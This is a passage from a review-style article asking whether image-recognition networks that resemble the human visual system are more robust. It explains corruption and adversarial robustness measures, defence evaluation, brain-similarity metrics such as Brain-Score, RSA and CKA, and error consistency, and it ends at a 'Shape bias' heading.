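# Does greater similarity to the human visual system make artificial networks more robust?

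## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Artificial neural networks can name the objects in clear photographs about as well as people can, but they are much less reliable when the picture changes. Noise, blur, an unfamiliar drawing style, or a tiny alteration computed to mislead the network can make it fail on an image that a person still recognises. Many researchers have reasoned that if human vision is robust, meaning that it keeps recognising an object through changes that leave the object the same, then a network that more closely resembles the human visual system should be more robust too. The idea comes from neuroscience, the experimental study of perception and computer security, and researchers in these fields do not all use "robust" to mean the same thing.

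The idea comes from the observation that people handle most kinds of image distortion better than networks do. In *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (2017), people and networks scored almost identically on clean images, but people scored far higher on distorted ones. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) made a larger comparison, testing three well-known networks and human observers on twelve kinds of distortion, with 82,880 laboratory trials. Observers saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, chair or truck. The networks did about as well as people on changes of colour and worse on nearly everything else.

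Training on distorted images did not make networks robust to new kinds of distortion. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on pictures with salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels), its accuracy fell to chance level on pictures with uniform noise, though the two kinds of noise look much alike to people. People can cope with distortions they have never seen before, and researchers hoped to copy this general ability.

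### Visual cortex and artificial networks

Object recognition in primates depends on the ventral stream, a chain of brain areas that runs from primary visual cortex (V1) through V2 and V4 to inferior temporal (IT) cortex. Cells in V1 respond to local edges and gratings. Experimenters can read an object's identity from activity in IT cortex. Recognition at a single glance takes less than 200 milliseconds, so many researchers think it relies mainly on one forward sweep through these areas, although feedback connections are everywhere in the primate brain.

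A convolutional network has a loosely similar structure. It slides small learned filters across the image and passes the results through further layers of filters, which respond to larger and more complex patterns. AlexNet, VGG and ResNet, which recur in this literature, are all convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other, so distant parts of the image can interact from the first layer. Both kinds of network usually learn from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with labels from 1,000 categories. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the network gives a low probability to the correct label.

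This procedure makes no reference to the brain. But *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026) recounts that Yamins and colleagues showed in 2014 that networks that are good at recognition also predict the responses of cells in V4 and IT cortex. This gave researchers a way to score a network's resemblance to the visual system and try to increase it. Brain-Score, a public platform, now rates models on many such measures.

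### Robustness to distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the images a model learned from and the images on which it has to work. The most widely used test of this kind comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Their dataset, ImageNet-C, applies 15 common corruptions to ImageNet pictures, among them several types of noise and blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression. Each comes at five levels of severity, which gives 75 test conditions. If $A_{c,s}$ is a model's accuracy on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its overall score is the plain average

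$$A = \frac{1}{15 \times 5}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\sum_{s=1}^{5} A_{c,s}.$$

Hendrycks and Dietterich preferred a variant called the mean corruption error. For each corruption, they add up the model's errors over the five severities and divide by the total for AlexNet, an early network used as the baseline. They then average the 15 ratios. AlexNet scores 100, and lower is better. A ResNet-50 scores 76.7. Some papers, such as *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020), report both this and the plain average error. The two can rank models differently, because dividing by AlexNet's errors gives extra weight to the corruptions on which AlexNet made few errors.

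A weakness of either average is that a model that does better on clean images will usually do better on corrupted ones too. ResNet-50 has a much lower mean corruption error than AlexNet, but Hendrycks and Dietterich found that it loses about as much accuracy between clean and corrupted images.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a correction which they call effective robustness. They took 78 ordinary ImageNet models, plotted accuracy on the shifted test set against accuracy on the standard one, and fitted a curve $\beta$ that gives the shifted accuracy to expect at any level of standard accuracy. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is the distance by which it beats that expectation:

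$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big).$$

In their example, one model falls from 80% to 75% under the shift and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second model has the higher raw accuracy on the shifted set. Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary models with 80% standard accuracy reach 70% on the shifted set, and that those with 90% reach 80%. Then the first model has an effective robustness of plus 5 points, and the second has minus 4.

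Effective robustness can also mislead, because a training method may move a model above the curve while lowering its accuracy on both test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the change in accuracy on the shifted test set that an intervention produces. On a test of small changes between neighbouring video frames, models with adversarial training (explained below) were on average 6.7 points above the curve, but the ResNet-50 models among them were 8.5 points less accurate on the hardest frames than a ResNet-50 with ordinary training. Both measures matter for brain-inspired methods, several of which lose some accuracy on clean images.

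Another kind of shift, besides corruption, comes from new photographs collected in a different way, with no artificial damage. Taori and colleagues tested 204 models and found that robustness to synthetic changes often carried over little or not at all to these natural shifts.

### Robustness to adversarial perturbation

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that someone computes in order to make a particular model err. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, and a model with weights $\theta$ and loss $L$, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

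$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

The attacker makes the loss as large as possible while keeping the size of the change within a budget $\epsilon$. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under such an attack.

The norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ measures the size of the change to the image. Most studies use the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. The $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can alter a few pixels strongly or many pixels slightly. Standard images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 1/255 therefore lets the attacker move every value by at most one step, and 8/255 allows eight steps, which still looks like a slight change. The usual budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of very small images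 in ten classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet.

A robust accuracy means little without its budget. At 4/255, the four strong ImageNet classifiers examined in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) kept between 42.2% and 62.3% accuracy, down from 71.0% to 79.7% on clean images. All four had been trained specifically to resist such attacks. Ordinary networks fail at much smaller budgets, which is why *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel), a survey of models from Brain-Score, used budgets of only 0.25/255 to 1/255. At the usual budgets, most of its models would have had close to zero accuracy, leaving nothing to compare. Success at 1/255 is thus weak evidence of robustness at 8/255. Other researchers instead report the smallest perturbation that changes the model's decision.

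In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's full architecture and weights, and can compute the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which a small change to the image raises the loss fastest. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size $\epsilon$ in the direction given by the gradient's signs. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each one, pulls the image back inside the perturbation budget. A black-box attacker has no gradients and must either query the model repeatedly or build a perturbation on a substitute network and hope that it transfers. White-box attacks are harder to withstand. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reported 46% accuracy for its CIFAR-10 model against white-box PGD and 64% against black-box transfer attacks.

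That model came from adversarial training, the most dependable defence so far. Its goal is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

At each step of adversarial training, an attack such as PGD alters every image in the batch to mislead the network, and the network then learns to give the altered images their correct labels. Running these attacks takes extra computation, and Mądry and colleagues found that the method also needs larger networks than ordinary training. Training against perturbations bounded in one norm gives only limited protection against those bounded in another.

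Either form of robustness can improve without the other. A corruption score is an average over disturbances chosen in advance, without reference to the model, whereas an adversarial score depends on the worst change within the budget, computed separately for each model. A network may handle all 75 conditions of ImageNet-C well and still have, for almost every image, some direction in which a tiny change flips its answer. Random noise will rarely hit that direction, but an attacker can find it quickly using the gradient. Similarly, resistance to changes of 8/255 does not guarantee resistance to fog, which alters pixels by far more than that and in a coherent pattern.

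Robustness to adversarial attacks partly overlaps with robustness to other disturbances. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence attackers had already defeated still made predictions much steadier under ordinary small disturbances. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, found that adversarially trained networks did better than ordinary ones on corrupted images but not as well as networks trained for corruptions. Anyone claiming that brain-like networks are "more robust" therefore needs to specify the disturbance.

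### Defences that only look strong

Adversarial robustness is unusually easy to overestimate, because high accuracy under attack can result from a poor attack as well as from a resistant model. The most common problem is gradient masking, where some property of the model gives the attacker useless gradients although damaging perturbations still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, and better attacks broke six of them completely and the seventh in part.

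Their paper also lists signs that something is wrong: a single-step attack beats a many-step one, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, or random search finds errors that gradient-based attacks miss. Two other signs are that allowing larger changes to the image doesn't make attacks more successful, and that allowing unlimited changes doesn't bring accuracy down to zero, since an attacker who can replace the whole image should always succeed.

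Masking can be unintentional. When a network is extremely confident in its answer, the gradient of the usual loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, which leaves a gradient attack with no direction to follow. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a CIFAR-10 model with this problem. The model appeared to keep about 80% accuracy against an attack on the usual loss, but its true accuracy under attack was at most 40%.

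Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, has become the standard test. It combines four attacks that need no tuning by hand:

- two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the usual loss and one with a loss that does not depend on the network's confidence;
- a method that searches for the smallest change that crosses the boundary to another class;
- Square Attack, a black-box random search that uses no gradients at all.

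An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models without random components and found 48 less robust than reported, 13 of them by more than 10 percentage points. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network lost only 3 points. Another defence's accuracy under attack fell from a reported 31.4% to zero.

Models with random internal noise need further care, and they matter here because some networks with a built-in model of V1 add noise in imitation of the variability of real neurons. Each time such a network processes an image it draws new noise $z$. A gradient from one pass shows how to raise the loss for that particular draw. On the next pass the draw is different, the gradient points elsewhere, and the attacker's steps partly cancel. The attack stalls, and the model looks robust. What the attacker should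 raise is the loss averaged over the noise, and the gradient of that average is simply the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_z\big[L(x,z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\nabla_x L(x,z)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L(x,z_i).$$

The attacker runs the same image through the network $n$ times and averages the gradients before taking each step. Croce and Hein used 20 passes per step. They re-examined nine results for randomised defences, and all nine came out lower than reported, with one falling from 40.8% to 18.2%. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defences, restricted the models it accepts because a standard attack can fail against some designs even when they are no more robust. A result for a noisy, brain-inspired network is therefore good evidence of robustness only if the attack averaged over the noise.

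### The argument in four premises

Few papers fully set out the argument that learning from human vision can improve artificial networks. Li and colleagues come close. They start from the robustness of the human visual system, attribute it to the features that brains learn from images, and ask how to give a machine the same tendency to learn such features. The full argument needs four premises.

1. *Human vision is robust where networks are not.* For corruptions, this was plainly true of the networks of 2018. It is less plain now. A retest of 52 models, which *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) reviews, included some that were highly robust to distortion, and the clearer remaining difference was in which images they got wrong. For adversarial perturbations the comparison is lopsided. The attacker computes the change from the network's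 own gradients and then shows the result to a person, whose visual system was never the target.

2. *The source of that robustness lies in the representations that brain recordings and behavioural tests sample.* It might lie elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues mention network architecture, training data and training methods as possible reasons for the gap, and people have had a lifetime of rain, fog and poor light. Feedback within the brain is another candidate, though probably not the whole story, since the human advantage in that study survived brief exposures and a mask of noise meant to limit feedback.

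3. *Similarity scores track the features responsible.* A score condenses the match between a network and many neurons or judgements into one figure. Two networks can reach the same figure through different features, and the part of the match that drives the score may have nothing to do with robustness.

4. *Raising the score, by design or by training, transfers the robustness.* This is a claim about intervention, and it can fail when everything before it holds. Neural regularisation, for instance, adds a term to the training loss that pulls a network's internal activity towards brain recordings. The extra term may make the network smoother, or less sensitive to fine detail, and the gain may come from that rather than from any likeness to a brain. A shuffled control tests the possibility: the researchers break the pairing between images and brain responses, train again, and see whether the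 benefit disappears.

The gap between people and networks, however large, supports only the first premise. The other three need separate evidence, and most of the disagreement in this field is about them.

### Three readings of the question

"Are more brain-like networks more robust?" can mean three different things, and evidence for one is easily taken as evidence for another.

One version of the question is whether similarity and robustness are correlated across existing models. Hoak and colleagues tested this by scoring 144 models on both. A strong correlation would be useful for choosing among models, but it could arise because both quantities depend on something else, such as the training data or a preference for coarse image structure over fine detail.

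The question can also be about whether similarity causes robustness. This is the reading that matters to engineers, and *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) adopts it in describing recent work where alignment with neural activity improves resistance to attack through a mechanism that remains poorly understood. Testing for causation requires making a network more similar to the human visual system while keeping architecture, data and training effort the same, then comparing it with a control network that received an equally strong but meaningless signal.

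Causation may also run the other way, with training for robustness making a network more brain-like. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) tests the hypothesis that a network trained to ignore the small changes people ignore may also come to represent images in general more as the brain does. It found evidence against this in recordings from macaque V4 and IT cortex. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026), by contrast, reports that adversarial training made a network better at predicting responses in V1 and V2.

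The direction of causation matters in practice. If robustness produces similarity and not the reverse, the two could be strongly correlated across models, but an engineer who collected brain recordings to train a safer network would still gain nothing from them.

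## How similarity to the visual system is measured

Testing any of these three readings requires a score for how closely a network resembles the visual system. Researchers compute this score from brain recordings or from recognition behaviour, and each can be compared using several measures that capture different kinds of resemblance. The choice of measure sometimes changes which of two networks scores as more brain-like.

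For a neural comparison, experimenters show the same $n$ images to a brain and to a network. The brain's responses form a matrix $Y$ with one row per image and one column per recording site. A site may be a single neuron or, in functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), a voxel, which is a small block of tissue whose blood oxygen level reflects the activity of many neurons. The responses of one network layer form a matrix $X$ with one row per image and one column per unit. The units have no predefined counterparts among the recording sites, and the numbers of units and sites are rarely equal. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways to handle this. Researchers can fit a mapping from units to recording sites, or they can compare which images produce similar responses within each system, which doesn't require matching the columns.

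### Linear predictivity

Linear predictivity measures how well a weighted sum of the network's unit activations, fitted to each recording site, predicts that site's responses to new images.

1. Split the images into a training set and a test set.
2. Find the weights that best reproduce the brain responses to the training images. The usual method, ridge regression, adds a penalty $\alpha$ that keeps the weights small:
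$$\hat W = \arg\min_W \; \|Y_{\text{train}} - X_{\text{train}}W\|^2 + \alpha\|W\|^2.$$
3. Apply these weights to the test images and compare the predictions $\hat y_i$ with the recorded responses $y_i$, either by their correlation or by the share of variance that the predictions explain:
$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}.$$
4. Divide the result by the noise ceiling, the score that a perfect model could expect on the same noisy recordings.

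The test set is essential because a network layer often has more units than the experiment has images. Some choice of weights will then reproduce the training responses exactly, even if those responses are random numbers. For example, in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) used about 5,900 features per layer to fit fMRI responses to 1,000 short video clips. They chose the penalty by cross-validation and the best layer on the training clips, then scored each model on 102 further clips.

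A noise ceiling is necessary because the response of a neuron or voxel to the same image varies between presentations. One way to estimate the ceiling is to show each image several times, average the responses over each half of the presentations, and correlate the two averages. If that correlation is 0.50, the Spearman–Brown formula, $2r/(1+r)$, gives a reliability of 0.67 for the full average. A perfect prediction would then correlate with the full average at $\sqrt{0.67} = 0.82$, which is the noise ceiling. A network whose predictions correlate with the full average at 0.41 has a score, after dividing by the ceiling, of $0.41/0.82 = 0.50$.

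Researchers can also compare a model's similarity to a brain with the similarity between two brains. Höfling and colleagues predicted each person's responses from the average of the other nine people in the experiment, which gave a high reference, and from single other people, which gave a low one. Feather and colleagues base a test on this kind of comparison. In their NeuroAI Turing Test, a model counts as brain-like if it resembles a brain as closely as one brain resembles another.

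### Representational similarity analysis and kernel alignment

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) needs no fitting. For each pair of images $i$ and $j$, the researcher takes the two response patterns across all recording sites and computes their dissimilarity, usually as one minus their correlation:

$$d_{ij} = 1 - \mathrm{corr}(y_i, y_j).$$

The same calculation on the network's units gives a second set of dissimilarities, and the RSA score is the correlation between the two sets. A high score means that images that produce similar responses across the brain's neurons also tend to produce similar responses across the network's units, even if individual units don't match individual neurons.

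To illustrate the method, suppose that a brain area with three neurons and a network layer with three units respond to images of a cat, a dog and a truck as follows.

| Image | Three neurons | Three network units |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3, 2, 1 | 2, 3, 1 |
| Dog | 2, 3, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Truck | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |

In the brain, the cat and dog patterns correlate at 0.5, so their dissimilarity is 0.5. The dissimilarity is 2 for cat and truck and 1.5 for dog and truck. In the network, the values for the same three pairs are 0.5, 1.5 and 2. The cat and dog are the most similar pair in both systems, but the truck is furthest from the cat in the brain and from the dog in the network. The correlation between (0.5, 2, 1.5) and (0.5, 1.5, 2) is 0.79. Some researchers correlate the ranks of the dissimilarities instead of their values, which lowers the score here to 0.50.

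Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing networks with each other, also works on pairs of images. It first subtracts from every unit and every neuron its mean response over the images. It then multiplies each pair of response patterns together, which gives one table of similarities for the network, $\tilde K = \tilde X \tilde X^{\top}$, and one for the brain, $\tilde L = \tilde Y \tilde Y^{\top}$. The score is

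$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} \tilde K_{ij}\tilde L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}\tilde K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij}\tilde L_{ij}^2}}.$$

*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes this as the cosine of the angle between the two tables. It runs from 0 to 1. For the cat, dog and truck, the tables are

$$\tilde K = \frac{1}{9}\begin{pmatrix} 8 & 2 & -10\\ 2 & 14 & -16\\ -10 & -16 & 26\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \tilde L = \frac{1}{9}\begin{pmatrix} 14 & 2 & -16\\ 2 & 8 & -10\\ -16 & -10 & 26\end{pmatrix}.$$

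Multiplying the two tables entry by entry and adding the products gives 1548/81. Doing the same for each table with itself gives 1656/81, so the CKA is $1548/1656 = 0.93$. The CKA is high because the large entries for the truck dominate both sums, and the two systems agree on the truck.

The same six response patterns thus give 0.50, 0.79 or 0.93, depending on the measure. An unpenalised linear fit would reproduce the three neurons' responses perfectly, since three units can fit any responses to three images. A raw similarity score therefore means little without the scores of other models or brains on the same measure and data.

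The measures also differ in which changes to a system's responses they ignore. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) notes that CKA stays the same if the responses are rotated or all rescaled by the same factor, but changes if some directions are stretched more than others. A linear fit can do this stretching itself. If a network carries a brain-like distinction in a faint signal that hardly affects the rest of its processing, regression can amplify that signal and count it towards the network's similarity score, whereas RSA and CKA mostly reflect whatever varies most. This matters for robustness because the network's own classifier may ignore the faint signal and base its answers on something quite different.

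### Brain-Score

Brain-Score collects many such comparisons on one platform. In the version that Hoak and colleagues used, it had 106 benchmarks in three groups.

The neural group covers V1, V2, V4 and IT cortex. Some of its benchmarks fit a linear mapping to recorded responses, and others compare dissimilarities. More than twenty of the V1 benchmarks instead check whether the network's units have the same spread of properties as V1 cells, such as preferred orientation, the size of the image region they respond to, or preferred spatial frequency (how fine a pattern they respond to most strongly).

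Seventeen of the behavioural benchmarks measure error consistency, which is whether a model and people fail on the same images. Others compare which categories they confuse, which of three objects they judge to be the odd one out, and how much accuracy they lose when an object appears upside down or in fragments.

The benchmarks in the engineering group measure performance without reference to any brain or observer. One is accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, but nearly all the others test performance under distribution shift. These tests use ImageNet-C, which is split into noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions; ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual settings; and the same 17 datasets that supply the error-consistency scores, here used to measure accuracy. The group also includes shape bias, which most researchers treat as behavioural.

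A total score that includes the engineering group already measures robustness, because ImageNet-C accuracy is part of it. Any correlation between the total and performance on ImageNet-C therefore holds partly by construction. This is less of a problem for adversarial robustness, since none of the benchmarks includes adversarial attacks, but the total would still mix resemblance to the visual system with general competence. Hoak and colleagues avoid the problem by analysing the three groups separately.

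A model's neural Brain-Score also depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. Ahlert and colleagues (2024), in *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?*, describe it as the average of four regional scores, so V1 counts for a quarter of it. In a plain average over the individual benchmarks, V1 would outweigh V2 by more than ten to one. Two papers that report a model's "neural Brain-Score" may therefore mean different quantities. Ahlert and colleagues also found a complete set of scores for only 88 models, presumably because some authors did not have their models rescored when the platform added new benchmarks.

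### Whether neural scores can tell models apart

Even a well-defined score is of little use if very different models get the same one. Höfling and colleagues tested whether this happens by comparing 47 image and video models with the fMRI responses of ten people watching three-second clips. The models included networks that learned from labels, picture-caption pairs, unlabelled video, and the three-dimensional layout of scenes. They called a model "effectively equivalent" to the best one for a brain region if its average score fell inside the 95% confidence interval of the best model's average.

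For most regions, several models met this criterion. V-JEPA 2, a family of video models that learn without labels, had the highest scores overall on both RSA and linear predictivity. Two versions of CLIP, which is trained on pictures with captions, scored nearly as high, as did a network trained to recover three-dimensional scenes. These models differ from V-JEPA 2, and mostly from one another, in training data, objective and architecture. In almost every region, the best models also predicted brain responses at least as well as one brain predicted another's, so linear predictivity can do little to distinguish them. RSA scores did not saturate in this way. The interval comes from only ten people. A larger sample would narrow it and might break some of the ties, but it would not change the finding that such dissimilar networks score almost alike.

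Their proposed remedy is to look at a whole pattern of scores. A network layer that really resembles V1 should resemble V2, V4 and the other regions to the same relative degree as another person's V1 does. If $M$ is any similarity measure, $\phi$ the layer and $\psi^1,\dots,\psi^N$ the brain regions, its alignment pattern is

$$a(\phi) = \big[M(\phi,\psi^1),\, M(\phi,\psi^2),\, \dots,\, M(\phi,\psi^N)\big],$$

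and the researchers correlate this list with the corresponding list for a real brain region. Brain patterns proved very stable from person to person. Many top-ranked models failed to reproduce them, and models with equivalent scores on a single region often had sharply different patterns.

Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, find a similar weakness inside a single region. A prediction score averages over every way in which a region's response can vary. If a region varies equally along two independent directions, a network that captures only the first and a network that captures only the second will both explain half the variance, though they have nothing in common. Nakamura and colleagues therefore used repeated recordings to find the directions in which a person's responses vary reproducibly. For each such direction $u_j$, they measured how much of it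 lies in the space of responses that a given source can predict:

$$c_j = \|Q^{\top}u_j\|^2,$$

where the columns of $Q$ span that space. A value of 1 means that the source recovers the direction fully, and 0 that it misses it.

The researchers applied this method to eight people who had viewed the same 515 photographs, in regions from V1 to V4. The first three directions carried 88.6% of the weight. Data from other people's brains recovered 0.959 of the leading direction and, on a weighted average, 0.868 of the first ten. The researchers then compared trained and random-weight versions of four standard architectures. In some cases, both versions predicted the brain about equally well but recovered different directions. Equal accuracy can therefore hide a mismatch, though this finding does not show that it usually does.

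A more direct test is to simulate data from a known model and see whether the evaluation identifies that model. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, did this for human judgements, using the same kind of linear fitting as in neural predictivity. They fitted 20 networks to about 4.5 million human choices from THINGS, a collection of object photographs with behavioural and brain data. For each choice, a person had picked the odd one out of three pictures. Each network then generated artificial choices, with as much random variation as people show, and Avitan and Golan fitted all 20 networks to these from scratch. The network that had generated the choices should have fitted them best.

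The method identified the true model in fewer than 80% of the simulations, even when fitted to millions of choices. That is well above the 5% expected from guessing, but the errors were systematic and favoured some networks over others. Avitan and Golan attribute them mainly to the linear transformation, which changes a network's similarity structure until different networks look alike. The test was also easier than a real comparison in one respect, because the candidates always included the true model, and no network in a real comparison is an exact model of the brain.

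Less flexible measures also have limits. Avitan and Golan recount that Kornblith and colleagues used CKA to match corresponding layers of separately trained networks where flexible measures failed, though overfitting might explain that failure. In later work by Han and colleagues, CKA did well when the true network was among the candidates but had trouble telling convolutional networks from transformers when the true network was missing.

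### The dispute over untrained networks

A dispute from 2026 shows how much a result can depend on a detail of data processing. Several groups had reported that networks with random weights match V1 at least as well as trained networks do. In April, *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026) reported that an untrained network had an RSA score of 0.053 against the V1 responses of three people to 720 THINGS photographs, while the same small network scored 0.022 after ordinary training. In May, a follow-up, *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (Leutenegger, 2026), reported that a single pass through the training data removed up to 90% of the similarity to V1.

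If this were right, it would be strange to seek similarity to V1 as a way to make networks more robust. The untrained network recognised objects only at chance level, yet it scored higher than one that could recognise objects, so the score is unlikely to reflect the features that keep recognition stable.

Both papers now carry notes that withdraw or qualify their main claims. A software error affected two of the four learning rules in the May paper. The larger problem emerged in November, when Leutenegger traced the advantage of untrained networks to how each voxel's average response was handled (*Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation*, 2026).

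In the cat, dog and truck example, suppose the three neurons have fixed baselines of 0, 10 and 20, which add to every response. The cat's pattern becomes 3, 12, 21 and the truck's becomes 1, 12, 23. These patterns correlate perfectly, so their dissimilarity falls from 2, the largest possible value, to 0, even though each neuron's responses to the two images differ by as much as before. Subtracting each neuron's average over the images removes the baselines. CKA includes this step, and a linear fit absorbs the baselines in its constant term, but they affect RSA with correlation distance unless the researcher subtracts the averages first.

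If the shared profile is not removed, the dissimilarity of two images depends largely on how strongly each one activates V1 overall, and images with more contrast activate it more strongly. The same happens in a network whose units have unequal average responses, and the effect was larger in the untrained network than in the trained one. Leutenegger measured the difference between the two networks' RSA scores after processing the voxel responses in several ways, using THINGS and the Natural Scenes Dataset, a larger fMRI collection with eight people. A positive difference means the untrained network scored higher.

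| Treatment of the voxel responses | THINGS, 720 images | Natural Scenes Dataset, 515 images |
|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | +0.100 | +0.116 |
| Normalised over the whole experiment | +0.030 | −0.012 |
| Normalised within each session | +0.005 | −0.012 |
| No normalisation, overall response strength factored out | +0.021 | −0.009 |

Normalising over the whole experiment did not remove the profile in THINGS because all 720 images came from one session, whose average differed from the experiment's average. The result for the unnormalised Natural Scenes data is the most persuasive because Leutenegger recorded and dated the prediction before downloading those data, and it held in all eight people. With linear predictivity, the trained network scored higher in both datasets at every level of spatial detail tested.

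Of 28 ways of running RSA on the THINGS data, five clearly favoured the untrained network, nine favoured the trained one, and 14 were inconclusive. An advantage under another distance measure persists in THINGS and remains unexplained. Of Leutenegger's 88 advance predictions, 24 failed. The tests cover one small network and six standard architectures, so they do not establish what caused other groups' earlier results.

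In the November paper, maps of just two image properties, local brightness and local contrast, predicted V1 responses better than every network did. On the Natural Scenes Dataset, the maps reached a correlation of 0.417, compared with 0.395 for the trained network and 0.342 for the untrained one. A network can therefore score fairly well on fMRI data from V1 by tracking brightness and contrast, which both people and fragile networks can do.

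### Error consistency and its ceiling

Behavioural measures don't require matching network units to neurons, because people and networks can give the same kind of answer. The most widely used test, model-vs-human, has 17 datasets. Twelve contain images with distortions of graded strength, such as added noise or reduced contrast. The other five contain sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, stylised pictures and images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure, which matches that of the 2018 experiment by Geirhos and colleagues. People see each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask, and choose one of 16 categories. The model classifies the same images into the same categories.

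Comparing accuracies would not show whether the two solve the task in the same way. A person and a model may each get 80% right and fail on entirely different pictures. Error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced in *Beyond accuracy*, measures whether they succeed and fail on the same ones. Let $p_h$ and $p_m$ be the accuracies of the human and the model. If their errors were independent, the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong would be

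$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_h p_m + (1-p_h)(1-p_m).$$

With $c_{\text{obs}}$ for the share actually observed, error consistency is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

An error consistency of 0 means that two observers agree no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means that they agree perfectly. The formula counts shared successes as well as shared failures. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann kept "error" in the name because two accurate observers agree on most images anyway, so their few errors are the informative trials.

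If a human has an accuracy of 0.80 and a model has an accuracy of 0.90, their chance agreement is $0.80 \times 0.90 + 0.20 \times 0.10 = 0.74$. If they actually agree on 82% of the images, then $\kappa = (0.82-0.74)/(1-0.74) = 0.31$. Out of 100 images, the human misses 20 and the model misses 10. They both miss six of the same images, compared with two expected by chance.

This model could not reach a kappa of 1. Even if all ten of its errors fell on images that the human also missed, the human would still make ten errors that the model does not. The highest possible agreement is $1 - |p_h - p_m| = 0.90$, so that

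$$\kappa_{\max} = \frac{1 - |p_h - p_m| - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}} = \frac{0.90-0.74}{0.26} = 0.62.$$

The ceiling drops quickly as the model improves. Against the same human, it is 1 for a model with an accuracy of 0.80, 0.35 at 0.95 and only 0.08 at 0.99. A model far more robust than people therefore cannot score as human-like on this measure, no matter how it recognises objects. Greater robustness raises the highest possible score for models less accurate than people and lowers it for models more accurate than people. A study could therefore find a positive or a negative correlation between similarity and robustness simply because its models are less or more accurate than the human observers.

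Wolff and colleagues computed the same trade-off for the whole model-vs-human test. The highest possible average consistency with the human observers is 0.674, at an accuracy of 0.67, and this maximum approaches zero as accuracy nears 100%. The average consistency between two people is only 0.43. A model could in principle be more consistent with people than they are with each other, presumably because it could reproduce their typical pattern of errors without any one person's lapses.

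The measure also depends on people making informative mistakes. With longer viewing times they would make fewer, and Wolff and colleagues expect that a larger share of the rest would come from lapses of attention and slips of the hand. Even under the standard conditions, kappa is based on relatively few trials. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) calculated confidence intervals for published values and concluded that the gap between humans and machines is probably real, but that the measure is too unstable to tell models apart. Many rankings of models by error consistency may therefore be little more than noise, unless the studies had enough trials to separate the models.

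### Shape bias

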